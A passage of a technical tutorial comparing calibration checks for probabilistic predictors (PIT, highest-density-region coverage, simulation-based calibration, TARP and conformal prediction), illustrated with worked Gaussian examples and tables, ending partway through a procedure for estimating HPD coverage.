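# Choosing a calibration check for probabilistic predictors: conformal prediction, highest-density regions, PIT, simulation-based calibration and TARP compared

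## What a calibrated prediction is, and one example to test the checks on

A probabilistic predictor is a person, formula or program that answers a question with a probability distribution over the possible answers instead of a single best guess. A calibration check compares the probabilities in those distributions with the answers that turn out to be true. If a weather service publishes a 90% range for the next day's temperature, the temperature should fall inside the range on about nine days in ten. Five tools for this are the probability integral transform (PIT), coverage of highest-density regions, simulation-based calibration (SBC), TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points) and conformal prediction. They respond to different errors, so a predictor can do well on one and badly on another.

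To predict a future outcome such as tomorrow's temperature, weather centres usually run a numerical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting states. They treat the resulting set of values, called an ensemble, as a sample from the distribution of possible temperatures. The next day, they can measure the true value.

In other problems, the data are already known and the unknown is a quantity that helped produce them. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a ball thrown with a fixed force at an unknown angle. The task is to infer the angle from a measured distance of 13 metres, which is affected by wind and measurement error. A low throw and a high throw can both land 13 metres away, while a throw at an angle in between lands farther away, so the right answer is a distribution with two peaks. We may never learn the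 angle of a real throw, but a simulator can produce any number of throws whose true angles are recorded. The simulator is a program that draws an angle from a prior (the distribution of angles before any measurement) and then draws a distance given that angle.

In both cases, we write x for the predictor's input, y for the unknown answer (or θ when the answer is a hidden parameter), q(y|x) for the predictive distribution, and p(y|x) for the true distribution of y among cases with input x.

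### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A predictor is *exact* if q(y|x) equals p(y|x) for every x. No predictor that sees only x can do better. An exact predictor can still be uncertain. If a throw is windy, for example, even perfect reasoning cannot determine the angle.

A predictor is *calibrated on average* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies when all cases are pooled. It is *calibrated for each input* if they also match among the cases that share one particular x. For regions of a stated probability, the corresponding measures are expected coverage, how often the regions contain the truth over all cases, and conditional coverage, how often they contain it at a given x. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) ranks calibration for the individual input as the strongest notion, calibration within groups as weaker, and average calibration as the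 weakest. Average calibration is also the easiest to measure. Calibration for each input is harder because, as Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRA*, the data normally contain only one true answer per input, and a frequency cannot be estimated from one answer.

*Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the predictions, so you can compute it without knowing any true answers.

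*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) distinguishes these properties with a simulated weather example. Write N(m, v) for the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Each day has an atmospheric state μ, drawn from N(0, 1), and an outcome drawn from N(μ, 1). An ideal forecaster sees μ and reports N(μ, 1). A climatological forecaster ignores μ and reports N(0, 2), the overall distribution of outcomes, every day. Over 10,000 simulated days, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%, so both are calibrated on average. But the climatological interval always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33, so it contains the outcome 98% of the time on days with μ = 0 and only 63% on days with μ = 2. It is also wider than the ideal forecaster's interval, at 4.65 compared with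 3.29. A predictor that always reports the overall distribution is therefore calibrated on average, but it is not calibrated for each input, not exact and not very sharp.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) calls a forecast auto-calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same predictive distribution, the outcomes behave like random draws from it. The climatological forecast meets this demanding condition because every case receives the same distribution, and that distribution is right for the whole pool. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) also classes both forecasters as auto-calibrated, and it distinguishes them by conditioning on μ, which the climatological forecast leaves out.

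Average calibration can also arise from errors that cancel, which is a worse state of affairs. Gneiting and Resin give an example with three equally common situations and an outcome that falls in a low, middle or high interval:

| Situation | Forecast probabilities (low, middle, high) | True probabilities (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |
| B | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
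| C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |

The forecast is wrong in all three situations, but pooling them hides the errors. In situation A, the range that contains the lowest quarter of the forecast's probability is the lower half of the low interval. Its true probability is also 0.25, because both distributions are flat within each interval. In B and C, the range is the whole low interval, and its true probability is 0.10 in B and 0.40 in C. The average over the three situations is 0.25, as the forecast implies, and the errors also cancel at the half and three-quarter marks.

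A predictor that is calibrated for each input is much closer to exact, but it can still be wrong if its calibration is checked only for some regions. Suppose a predictor puts the 5% and 95% points in the right place at every x but spreads the probability evenly between them. Its central 90% intervals have the right conditional coverage, but the distribution inside them is wrong. A predictor is exact only if its probabilities are correct for every possible region at every x.

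Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, but how safe that advice is depends on the kind of calibration. They construct a pair of forecasts that is calibrated on average but has a smaller total variance than the true distributions, so a sharper forecast that is calibrated on average can still be worse. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), the advice holds among auto-calibrated forecasts, where maximising sharpness is equivalent to minimising expected loss.

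### Why a good score is not a calibration check

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty once the true answer is known. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the predictor reports the distribution from which the answer really comes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The logarithmic score is −log q(y|x), the negative logarithm of the predicted density at the true answer. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the integral over t of (F(t|x) − 1{y ≤ t})², where F is the predicted cumulative distribution and 1{y ≤ t} equals 1 if y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. For a prediction that puts all its probability on one point, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. Both rules penalise a predictor for stating wrong probabilities and for being vague. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023)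 writes the mean CRPS as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much the mean score would fall if the predicted distributions were recalibrated, discrimination is how much better those recalibrated distributions score than always reporting the overall distribution, and uncertainty is the difficulty of the problem itself. A middling mean score is therefore not enough to tell whether a predictor is calibrated but vague or informative but miscalibrated.

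A better-calibrated model can have a worse score. Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, trained several models to recover a number z from a noisy measurement of z², where +z and −z are equally plausible. A model that could report only a single bell curve had the smallest calibration error, 0.0057, and a mean CRPS of 1.509 (lower is better). Two models that could represent both peaks had calibration errors of 0.0109 and 0.0117 but much better CRPS values of 1.286 and 1.285. Training on a strictly proper score does not guarantee calibration. Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*, trained a flexible model on the logarithmic score for 18 real datasets with 2 to 16 outcomes each, and found substantial miscalibration on most of them.

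### Ranking the truth

All five tools can be understood as ways of ranking the true answer. Each starts with a test quantity f(y, x), a function that turns an answer of any dimension into one number. Meteorologists call it a pre-rank function. In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) argue that the choice of function has few restrictions, so forecasters can pick one that isolates whatever they want to examine.

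For one case with input x and true answer y, we draw M answers from q(y|x) and compute the test quantity for each draw and for the truth. The rank is the number of draws whose value is below the true one, so it ranges from 0 to M. If the predictor is exact, the truth and the M draws are M + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so every rank has probability 1/(M + 1). With 99 draws, each rank from 0 to 99 has a probability of 1%. This still holds when values tie if the ties are broken at random, as *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) does in its version of SBC. Over many cases, the histogram of ranks should be flat apart from chance variation.

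This argument holds for any test quantity f. If the ranks depart from uniformity by more than chance would explain, q(y|x) differs from p(y|x) for at least some inputs. Uniform ranks don't prove that the two are equal, because errors at some inputs may offset errors at others, as in the three situations above, or f may discard the feature that is wrong. The choice of f therefore largely determines which errors a check can detect.

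| Tool | Test quantity | What the truth is ranked among |
|---|---|---|
| PIT | the value y itself | the model's own distribution for the same case |
| SBC | usually each parameter's value | draws from the model for the same case |
| HPD coverage | the predicted density at y | draws from the model for the same case |
| TARP | the distance from y to a reference point | draws from the model for the same case |
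| Conformal prediction | a nonconformity score | the scores of other cases |

The PIT needs no draws if the cumulative distribution is available, because the PIT value F(y|x) is the share of predicted probability at or below the truth. The highest posterior density (HPD) region is the smallest region that holds a given share of the predicted probability. Ranking by density gives the share of probability in the smallest HPD region that contains the truth. TARP ranks by distance, which gives the share of predicted probability that lies closer to the reference point than the truth does.

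Conformal prediction instead compares each case with other cases whose answers are known. It gives each case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the answer fits the prediction, and ranks one case's score among the others. The ranks are uniform if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This doesn't require a good model, so conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for any model, but uniform conformal ranks are no evidence that the model's own probabilities are right.

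Conformal prediction and an HPD coverage check can use the same test quantity but differ in the comparison group. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) uses the negative logarithm of the predicted density as its nonconformity score, which gives prediction sets shaped like HPD regions. An HPD coverage check also orders answers by density, but it compares the truth with the model's own draws. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026), which forecasts lesion size from medical scans, evaluates the two kinds of output separately. It reports a PIT error only for the raw predictive distributions and judges the conformal intervals by measures such as coverage and width.

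### The running example

To compare the tools on the same faults, we need a problem with a known exact answer. Let a hidden parameter θ come from N(0, 1), and let the data be x = θ + noise, with the noise also from N(0, 1). For example, θ could be how far a room's temperature is from its usual value, and x the reading of a poor thermometer whose errors vary as much as the room's temperature. The imaginary weather office had the same two variables, but its forecaster predicted the noisy outcome from the hidden state, while the predictor here infers the hidden state from the noisy outcome.

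By Bayes' rule, the density of θ given x is proportional to exp(−θ²/2) · exp(−(x − θ)²/2). Completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(θ − x/2)²), so the exact predictor is the normal distribution N(x/2, 1/2). Its mean is half the reading, because noise accounts for half of the reading's variance, and its standard deviation is √(1/2), or about 0.707.

Three faulty predictors receive the same x. NARROW has the right centre but half the exact standard deviation, so it is overconfident. SHIFTED has the right width, but its centre is too high by half the exact standard deviation, about 0.354. PRIOR-ONLY does not use the reading and always reports N(0, 1), the overall distribution of θ. Modrák and colleagues note that some approximate algorithms may have this last fault, learning nothing from the data and returning the prior.

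| Predictor | Distribution reported | Central 95% interval at x = 2 | Mean CRPS | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | N(x/2, 1/2) | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.399 | 1.07 |
| NARROW | N(x/2, 1/8) | 0.31 to 1.69 | 0.431 | 1.88 |
| SHIFTED | N(x/2 + 0.354, 1/2) | −0.03 to 2.74 | 0.448 | 1.20 |
| PRIOR-ONLY | N(0, 1) | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.564 | 1.42 |

Each value in the CRPS column is the average of a closed-form score over all cases. For a normal prediction with standard deviation σ, the score is σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z is the error divided by σ, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) uses the same formula to evaluate predicted properties of silicon.

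Both scores rank the exact predictor first, as strictly proper scores must, but they rank the faulty predictors differently. NARROW is the best of the faulty predictors by CRPS and the worst by the logarithmic score, which penalizes a predictor severely when the truth lands where it put almost no probability. The decomposition of Arnold and colleagues explains the CRPS column. NARROW and SHIFTED score 0.032 and 0.049 worse than the exact predictor, entirely because of miscalibration, since correcting their width or centre would make them exact. PRIOR-ONLY is the only one of the three that is calibrated on average, but it has the worst CRPS, 0.165 worse than the exact predictor, because it fails to tell one case from another.

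A fourth fault, WRONG CORRELATION, needs two outcomes. The exact distribution of the pair (y₁, y₂) is normal with mean zero, unit variances and a correlation of 0.8 at every input, and the predictor reports the same means and variances but a correlation of 0. The predicted distribution of each outcome on its own is therefore exactly right, but the joint distribution is wrong. The true variance is 3.6 for the sum y₁ + y₂ and 0.4 for the difference y₁ − y₂, while the predictor implies 2 for both. CRPS applied to each outcome separately cannot detect the fault, but the logarithmic score of the pair is worse than the exact predictor's by 0.51 on average. Modrák and colleagues test SBC on a similar example and name a common method that makes this error by design, mean-field variational inference. It approximates a joint distribution by treating the parameters as independent, so it can never recover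 a correlation between them.

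## The probability integral transform for a single outcome

When the unknown is a single number, the PIT value of a case is F(y|x), the predicted cumulative distribution evaluated at the true answer. In the running example, the exact predictor gives N(1, 1/2) for a reading of x = 2. If the true θ is 1.5, the PIT value is Φ(0.5/0.707) = 0.76, because 76% of the predicted probability lies at or below 1.5. A PIT value near 0 means the truth fell in the lower tail of the prediction, and a value near 1 means it fell in the upper tail.

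### Why an exact predictor gives uniform PIT values

Fix an input x, let Y be the true answer, and let U = F(Y|x). Assume that F is continuous and strictly increasing in y, so that it has an inverse F⁻¹. If the predictor is exact, then for any u between 0 and 1,

P(U ≤ u | x) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u|x) | x) = F(F⁻¹(u|x) | x) = u.

The first equality applies the inverse to both sides of the inequality. The second holds because the predictor is exact, meaning that the true probability of an answer at or below any point equals the predicted probability. So U is uniform between 0 and 1 at every x, and it stays uniform when we pool cases with different inputs. The result still holds if F is flat over a range of values, because the true answer never falls there.

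Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform to Pearson in 1933, although most authors credit Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952), which extended it to several variables and used it to test whether a sample came from one fixed distribution. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) proposed using PIT values to judge forecasters, who issue a new distribution for every case. Under his prequential principle, we assess a forecaster only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, however the forecasts were made, so the same check applies to a person, a formula or a neural network.

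Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) brought the method to economics in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*. They tested for exactness because people who use forecasts for different purposes may disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better, while the exact distribution serves every user at least as well as any other. They also proved that if each day's forecast in a time series is exact given everything observed up to the day before, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. They are independent because each day's value has the same uniform distribution whatever the earlier values were.

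### The shape that each fault produces

For a predictor that may be wrong, let G(y|x) be the true cumulative distribution. Then P(U ≤ u | x) = G(F⁻¹(u|x) | x), and differentiating with respect to u gives the density of the PIT values:

h(u|x) = p(y|x) / q(y|x), evaluated at y = F⁻¹(u|x).

The height of the PIT histogram at u is therefore the true density divided by the predicted density at the answer whose PIT value is u. The height is above 1 where the predictor assigned too little probability and below 1 where it assigned too much.

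NARROW has the right centre but half the right standard deviation. Let z be the signed distance of an answer from the predicted centre, in predicted standard deviations, so that u = Φ(z). The answer is then z/2 true standard deviations from the centre. The expected height of the normalised PIT histogram at u is the true density divided by the predicted density, ½·exp(3z²/8), which equals 0.5 in the middle and grows without limit towards both ends. The histogram is U-shaped because the predictor is overconfident, so the truth falls in the predicted tails more often than it should.

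A predictor with twice the right standard deviation gives the ratio 2·exp(−3z²/2), which equals 2 in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. An underconfident predictor therefore produces a hump. For SHIFTED, whose centre is half a standard deviation too high, the ratio is exp(−z/2 − 1/8). It falls steadily from left to right, because the truth tends to fall in the lower part of a prediction that is too high. A predictor that is too low gives the mirror image.

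| Predictor | PIT values below 0.1 | PIT values from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT values above 0.9 | Mean PIT value | Coverage of central 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 90% |
| NARROW | 26% | 10% | 26% | 0.50 | 59% |
| Twice the right standard deviation | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 99.9% |
| SHIFTED | 22% | 18% | 4% | 0.36 | 86% |
| PRIOR-ONLY | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 90% |

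The coverage column adds no evidence beyond the PIT values, because a central 90% interval contains the true outcome exactly when its PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95. NARROW's intervals extend only 0.82 true standard deviations either side of the centre, so they contain a normally distributed outcome 59% of the time.

Published papers sometimes reverse the meanings of the first two shapes. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, attribute a U shape to a distribution that is too wide and a hump to one that is too narrow. They are describing rank histograms, which take the same shapes as PIT histograms, so the density ratio above shows that the two labels should be swapped.

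More complicated faults produce histograms that combine these shapes. Diebold and colleagues used a standard normal distribution to forecast simulated financial returns that had more mass in the centre and in the tails. The PIT histogram had a bump in the middle and a wing at each end, a shape they call a butterfly.

A U-shaped PIT histogram can come from predictions that are too narrow, but also from conditional bias, meaning errors of location that differ from one situation to another (Hamill, 2001, *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*). In a weather example from Gneiting and colleagues, the outcome comes from N(μ, 1), and one forecaster reports either N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1), chosen by coin toss. Every forecast has the right width, but the two biases give one falling and one rising PIT density, and their average is U-shaped. This average is e^(−1/2)·cosh(z),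 where z is the standard normal quantile of the PIT value. It equals 0.61 in the middle and 1.63 at a PIT value of 0.05 or 0.95. The 90% intervals cover only 74% of outcomes. Someone who read the histogram as overconfidence would widen forecasts that were already wide enough.

Errors in the measured truth have a similar effect, and Hamill warns that they must be taken into account. Suppose we check the exact predictor of θ against a second thermometer whose errors have variance 1/2. The gap between prediction and measurement then has twice the predicted variance of θ, so the 90% intervals appear to contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

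### Wrong predictors with flat histograms

Uniform PIT values, like uniform ranks, are necessary but not sufficient for exactness. The pooled histogram is the average of h(u|x) over all inputs, and that average can equal 1 for every u even if h(u|x) is not uniform at any input. The simplest example is PRIOR-ONLY, which always reports the overall distribution of θ. Its pooled PIT values are exactly uniform, but their mean is 0.79 at x = 2 and 0.21 at x = −2. This difference is visible only when PIT values are examined as a function of x.

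PRIOR-ONLY at least reports a distribution that is right for the whole pool. Hamill gave an example in which the forecasts are wrong in several different ways and the histogram is still nearly flat. In the version that Gneiting and colleagues simulated, a head forecaster hands each day's task to one of three students at random. The first reports N(μ + 0.5, 1), the second N(μ − 0.5, 1) and the third N(μ, 1.69). Their separate histograms are a falling slope, a rising slope and a hump:

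| PIT value | Centre too high | Centre too low | Too wide | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.01 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 2.01 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The two sloped histograms combine into a shallow U, and the hump-shaped one offsets it, so the overall PIT histogram is nearly flat. Gneiting and colleagues show that the share of PIT values below any level p differs from p by at most 0.0032. In their 10,000 simulated days, the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes.

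Their "unfocused" forecaster removes that small discrepancy. It is given μ, tosses a coin to choose τ = 1 or τ = −1, and reports an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1). Set μ = 0. When τ = 1, the predicted cumulative distribution is ½{Φ(y) + Φ(y − 1)}. Let a be the point where this equals p. The PIT value is at most p exactly when the outcome is at most a, which has true probability Φ(a). When τ = −1, the predicted cumulative distribution is ½{Φ(y) + Φ(y + 1)}. At y = a − 1, this is ½{Φ(a − 1) + Φ(a)}, which equals p, so the PIT value is at most p with true probability Φ(a − 1). Averaged over the coin toss, the probability is ½{Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)}, which equals p by the definition of a.

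The PIT values are therefore exactly uniform, although every forecast is wrong. The outcome falls below the forecast median 69% of the time when τ = 1 and 31% of the time when τ = −1. Interval width and CRPS do reveal the errors. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals have a width of 3.29 and its mean CRPS is 0.56, compared with 3.68 and 0.63 for the unfocused forecaster and 3.62 and 0.61 for Hamill's forecaster.

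In a time series, checking the PIT values in order can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the histogram. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 daily returns from a GARCH model, in which calm and turbulent periods alternate because each day's variance depends on the previous days. They fitted forecasts on the first half and tested them on the second. One forecast was the overall distribution of returns, repeated every day. This forecast has the same fault as PRIOR-ONLY, yet its histogram was almost perfect. But its PIT values clustered near 0 and 1 in turbulent periods and near the middle in calm ones, so their squared deviations from the mean were strongly correlated from day to day. A forecast from the correct type of model passed both checks. Checking the order is less useful in the running example, because the cases are independent and so are PRIOR-ONLY's PIT values.

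Forecasts made more than one day ahead overlap, so neighbouring PIT values can depend on each other even when the forecasts are exact. For two-day-ahead forecasts, Diebold and colleagues suggest testing the odd and even days as separate series.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues proposed the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration because the PIT could not separate the ideal forecaster from the climatological, unfocused and Hamill forecasters. The running example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a predictor multiplies the thermometer reading x by a number a and reports N(ax, v). The error θ − ax is normal with variance 1 − 2a + 2a². If v equals that variance, the PIT values are exactly uniform, so every value of a gives a predictor with a flat histogram. PRIOR-ONLY has a = 0 and v = 1. The predictor with a = 1 is centred on the reading itself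 and reports N(x, 1). The variance is smallest at a = 1/2, where v = 1/2, so the sharpest predictor with a flat histogram in this family is the exact predictor.

The counterexample in the previous section showed that the principle has no such guarantee in general, but Gneiting and colleagues proved a limited version for forecasters who report the same distribution every time. If such a forecaster has uniform PIT values, the variance it reports is at least the average variance of the true distributions, and equals that average only if the true distributions all have the same mean. PRIOR-ONLY satisfies this bound, since it reports a variance of 1 and the exact variance is 1/2.

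The same family helps to explain a problem in weather forecasting. In *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) show that an ensemble can have a flat rank histogram, the PIT histogram's counterpart for a finite set of forecasts, even when its values vary too much or too little over the whole period. The predictions of N(x, 1) vary too much, since their variance pooled over all readings is 3, whereas θ has variance 1. At x = 2 the predictor is centred on 2 and the truth on 1, so the truth tends to be less extreme than predicted. With a = 1/4 the pooled variance is 0.75, which is too small, and the truth tends to be more extreme than predicted. Dirkson and Buehner think it plausible that operational forecasts behave this way, and warn that tuning an ensemble until its histogram is flat can make the forecasts worse. They recommend measuring three quantities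 separately: the bias of the mean, the bias of the pooled variance, and the difference between how strongly ensemble members correlate with each other and with the truth.

Comparing the pooled predictions with the pooled outcomes checks marginal calibration, one of three kinds of calibration that Gneiting and colleagues define. In each definition, F is the predicted cumulative distribution for a case, G is the true one, and the average is taken over many cases.

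- Probabilistic calibration: the average of G(F⁻¹(p)) equals p for every p between 0 and 1. This amounts to uniform PIT values.
- Marginal calibration: the average of F(t) equals the average of G(t) for every threshold t. In practice, we plot the average predicted distribution against the distribution of the observed outcomes.
- Exceedance calibration: the average of G⁻¹(F(t)) equals t for every threshold t. For each case, we take the predicted probability of staying at or below t and find the threshold that truly has this probability. These thresholds should average to t.

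Exceedance calibration is mainly of theoretical interest, because G is unknown and Gneiting and colleagues saw no obvious way to check it on data. The three kinds are logically independent, as their constructed forecasters show:

| Forecaster | Distribution reported | Probabilistic | Marginal | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | yes | yes | no |
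| Unfocused | equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ ± 1, 1) | yes | no | no |
| Mean-biased | N(μ ± 1, 1) | no | no | yes |
| Sign-biased | N(−μ, 1) | no | yes | yes |
| Mixed | climatological or sign-biased, by coin toss | no | yes | no |

A marginal check detects the unfocused forecaster, because its pooled forecasts have variance 2.5 while the outcomes have variance 2. In the running example, it detects every flat-histogram predictor N(ax, v) except the exact predictor and PRIOR-ONLY. Missing PRIOR-ONLY is serious because the only remaining evidence against it is its lack of sharpness, or a score that takes sharpness into account.

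Interval coverage may be a poor measure of a method's quality. Gneiting and colleagues compared 5,136 two-hour-ahead wind speed forecasts from each of three methods at a wind farm site in the United States. The simplest method added each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. Its 50% and 90% intervals covered 50.9% and 89.2% of outcomes. An autoregressive model, which predicts from a weighted sum of past values, covered 55.6% and 90.4%, and a more elaborate model that also used spatial information covered 51.2% and 88.4%. These figures alone give no reason to prefer either statistical model to the simplest method.

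### Discrete outcomes

The proof of uniformity requires a continuous outcome. Suppose an exact predictor gives rain a 30% chance, and we code dry as 0 and wet as 1. The PIT value is F(0) = 0.7 on dry days and F(1) = 1 on wet days, so the histogram has two spikes instead of being flat.

The randomised PIT spreads each spike over the interval that belongs to it. Let F(y−) be the predicted probability of an answer strictly below y, and draw V uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomised value is

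U = F(y−) + V·(F(y) − F(y−)).

On dry days this value is uniform between 0 and 0.7, and on wet days between 0.7 and 1. If the predictor is exact, 70% of days are dry and 30% are wet, so the values over all days are uniform between 0 and 1. For a continuous outcome, F(y−) equals F(y) and the formula reduces to the ordinary PIT.

The same randomisation works for predictors that supply only draws. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, count the draws below the truth, N, and the draws equal to it, N*, and use (N + V(N* + 1))/(m + 1) for m draws. Ties are common in one of their applications, rainfall, where many draws and outcomes can be exactly zero. Because of the randomisation, two people with the same data will get slightly different histograms.

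### Several outcomes

With several outcomes, we can compute a PIT value for each one separately, but WRONG CORRELATION, whose only fault lies in the joint distribution, passes that test. Rosenblatt's transform keeps the relation between the outcomes by taking them in sequence:

u₁ = F(y₁|x), u₂ = F(y₂|y₁, x), u₃ = F(y₃|y₁, y₂, x), and so on.

If the predictor is exact, u₂ is uniform whatever y₁ was, so it is independent of u₁. The same argument applies to each later value, so the vector (u₁, …, u_k) is uniform on the k-dimensional cube. We therefore have to test the values jointly. WRONG CORRELATION treats the outcomes as independent, so its u₂ is the ordinary PIT value of y₂. Both values are uniform on their own, but their correlation is 0.79 when it should be 0.

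The result also depends on the order in which we take the outcomes. Suppose the true pair is the same as before, with unit variances and correlation 0.8, and a different predictor gives y₁ a variance of 4 but has the correct distribution of y₂ given y₁. If we start with y₁, its histogram has a strong hump and the histogram for y₂ given y₁ is flat, so the error seems to be in y₁. If we start with y₂, its histogram has a strong hump because the predictor implies a variance of 2.92 for it. The predicted standard deviation of y₁ given y₂ is 0.70 and the actual one, measured around the predicted mean, is 0.67, so the second histogram is almost flat and the error seems to be in y₂.

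There are k! possible orders for k outcomes, or 120 for five. Rosenblatt acknowledged the suspicion that an experimenter could try them all and report the most convenient one, though he thought the same danger arises whenever several tests are available. Diebold and colleagues regard the many orders as a wealth of information about the forecast. Both are right, but the order should be fixed in advance for the result to count as a test. The transform also needs the conditional distribution of each outcome given the earlier ones, and a predictor that supplies only joint draws does not provide this directly.

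Pre-rank functions avoid the choice of order, because we compute only one PIT value, that of f(y, x) under the distribution the predictor implies for it. For WRONG CORRELATION, the sum y₁ + y₂ varies more than predicted, so its PIT histogram is U-shaped and its central 90% intervals cover only 78% of outcomes. The difference y₁ − y₂ varies less than predicted, so its histogram is hump-shaped and its intervals cover nearly 100%. Hamill reported that weather models with correct variances but wrong covariances between grid points can likewise have flat histograms for single variables but not for combinations of variables. However, we have to guess which combinations matter.

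### Repairing a predictor with its PIT values

We can also use PIT values to correct a predictor. We compute them on cases held out from training, let R(u) be the share at or below u, and replace the predicted distribution F(y|x) with R(F(y|x)). If R is the true cumulative distribution of the PIT values and is continuous, the new values R(U) are uniform, by the theorem at the start of this section. In 1998, Diebold and colleagues described the equivalent operation on densities, which multiplies the predicted density at y by the height of the PIT histogram at F(y|x). Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon applied the idea to neural networks in 2018, fitting R by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

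The repair recovers the exact predictor from two of the faulty ones. For NARROW, R(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2), which doubles the predicted standard deviation and gives N(x/2, 1/2). For SHIFTED, R(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 1/2), which moves the centre down by half a standard deviation and gives the same distribution. A single correction works for each predictor because its fault is the same at every input. With few cases, the estimate of R may be poor, and Diebold and colleagues caution that the corrected forecast could then be worse than the original.

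For PRIOR-ONLY, R(u) = u, so the repair changes nothing. It can also hide a fault that the PIT histogram had revealed. Suppose a predictor centres its prediction on the thermometer reading x but reports the exact predictor's variance, giving N(x, 1/2). Its histogram is U-shaped because its errors have variance 1. The repair widens the prediction to N(x, 1), which has uniform PIT values, but the real fault was the centre, which should be x/2. The repaired predictor has the same mean CRPS as PRIOR-ONLY, and its PIT histogram no longer shows a fault.

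Wang and colleagues try to remove such faults before the PIT step. They use one set of held-out cases to correct the centre and spread of the draws, optionally as smooth functions of the input, and a second set to estimate R. A correction that depends on the input could move the centre from x to x/2, which no function of u alone can do. Correcting the draws first also matters when a predictor supplies only draws, because R only reweights them and cannot place probability outside their range. The proof of calibration in finite samples requires exchangeable cases and covers the average over all inputs, so the accuracy of the probabilities at a particular x still depends on how well the first correction fits.

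## Coverage of highest-density regions

The PIT ranks answers from low to high, so to use it on a joint prediction of several outcomes, we have to break the prediction into a sequence or reduce the outcomes to one combination. In any number of dimensions, we can instead rank the possible answers from highest to lowest density under the prediction and check how far down that ranking the truth falls.

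### The smallest region with a given probability

The HPD region at level c is the set of answers whose predicted density is at least t, {y : q(y|x) ≥ t}, where we choose the threshold t so that the region holds probability c. No smaller region holds as much probability, because answers outside the region have lower density and would take up more space to hold the same probability as any part they replaced.

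HPD regions differ most clearly from central intervals when the distribution has two peaks, as when we know z² but not the sign of z. Suppose the prediction is an equal mixture of N(−2, 0.25) and N(2, 0.25). The central 90% interval runs from −2.64 to 2.64 and includes 0, where the density is about 1,500 times lower than at the peaks. The 90% HPD region splits into two pieces, from −2.82 to −1.18 and from 1.18 to 2.82, with a total length of 3.29, compared with 5.28 for the central interval. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) gives this gain in precision as a reason to prefer HPD regions to intervals based on quantiles. Conformal sets built from a density, as in *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions* (2024), can split in the same way.

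### Checking coverage without building regions

To measure coverage directly, we would have to find the threshold t for every case and every level. Instead, we can compute one number per case, s, which is the share of predicted probability that has a higher density than the truth. The truth lies inside the region at level c exactly when s is at most c, so we can use the same s for every level. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*.

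In the PIT example, the exact prediction is N(1, 1/2) and the true θ is 1.5. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 have a higher density than the true value, and they hold 52% of the probability. The true value is therefore inside the 60% region but outside the 50% region.

In practice, we estimate s from draws:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and run the simulator, which gives a true θ and an input x. For forecasts, take a past input and its outcome.
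2. Draw M values from q(·|x).
3. Evaluate the predicted density at each draw and at the truth, and count the draws with a higher density than the truth. Call this count k.
4. Repeat for N cases.
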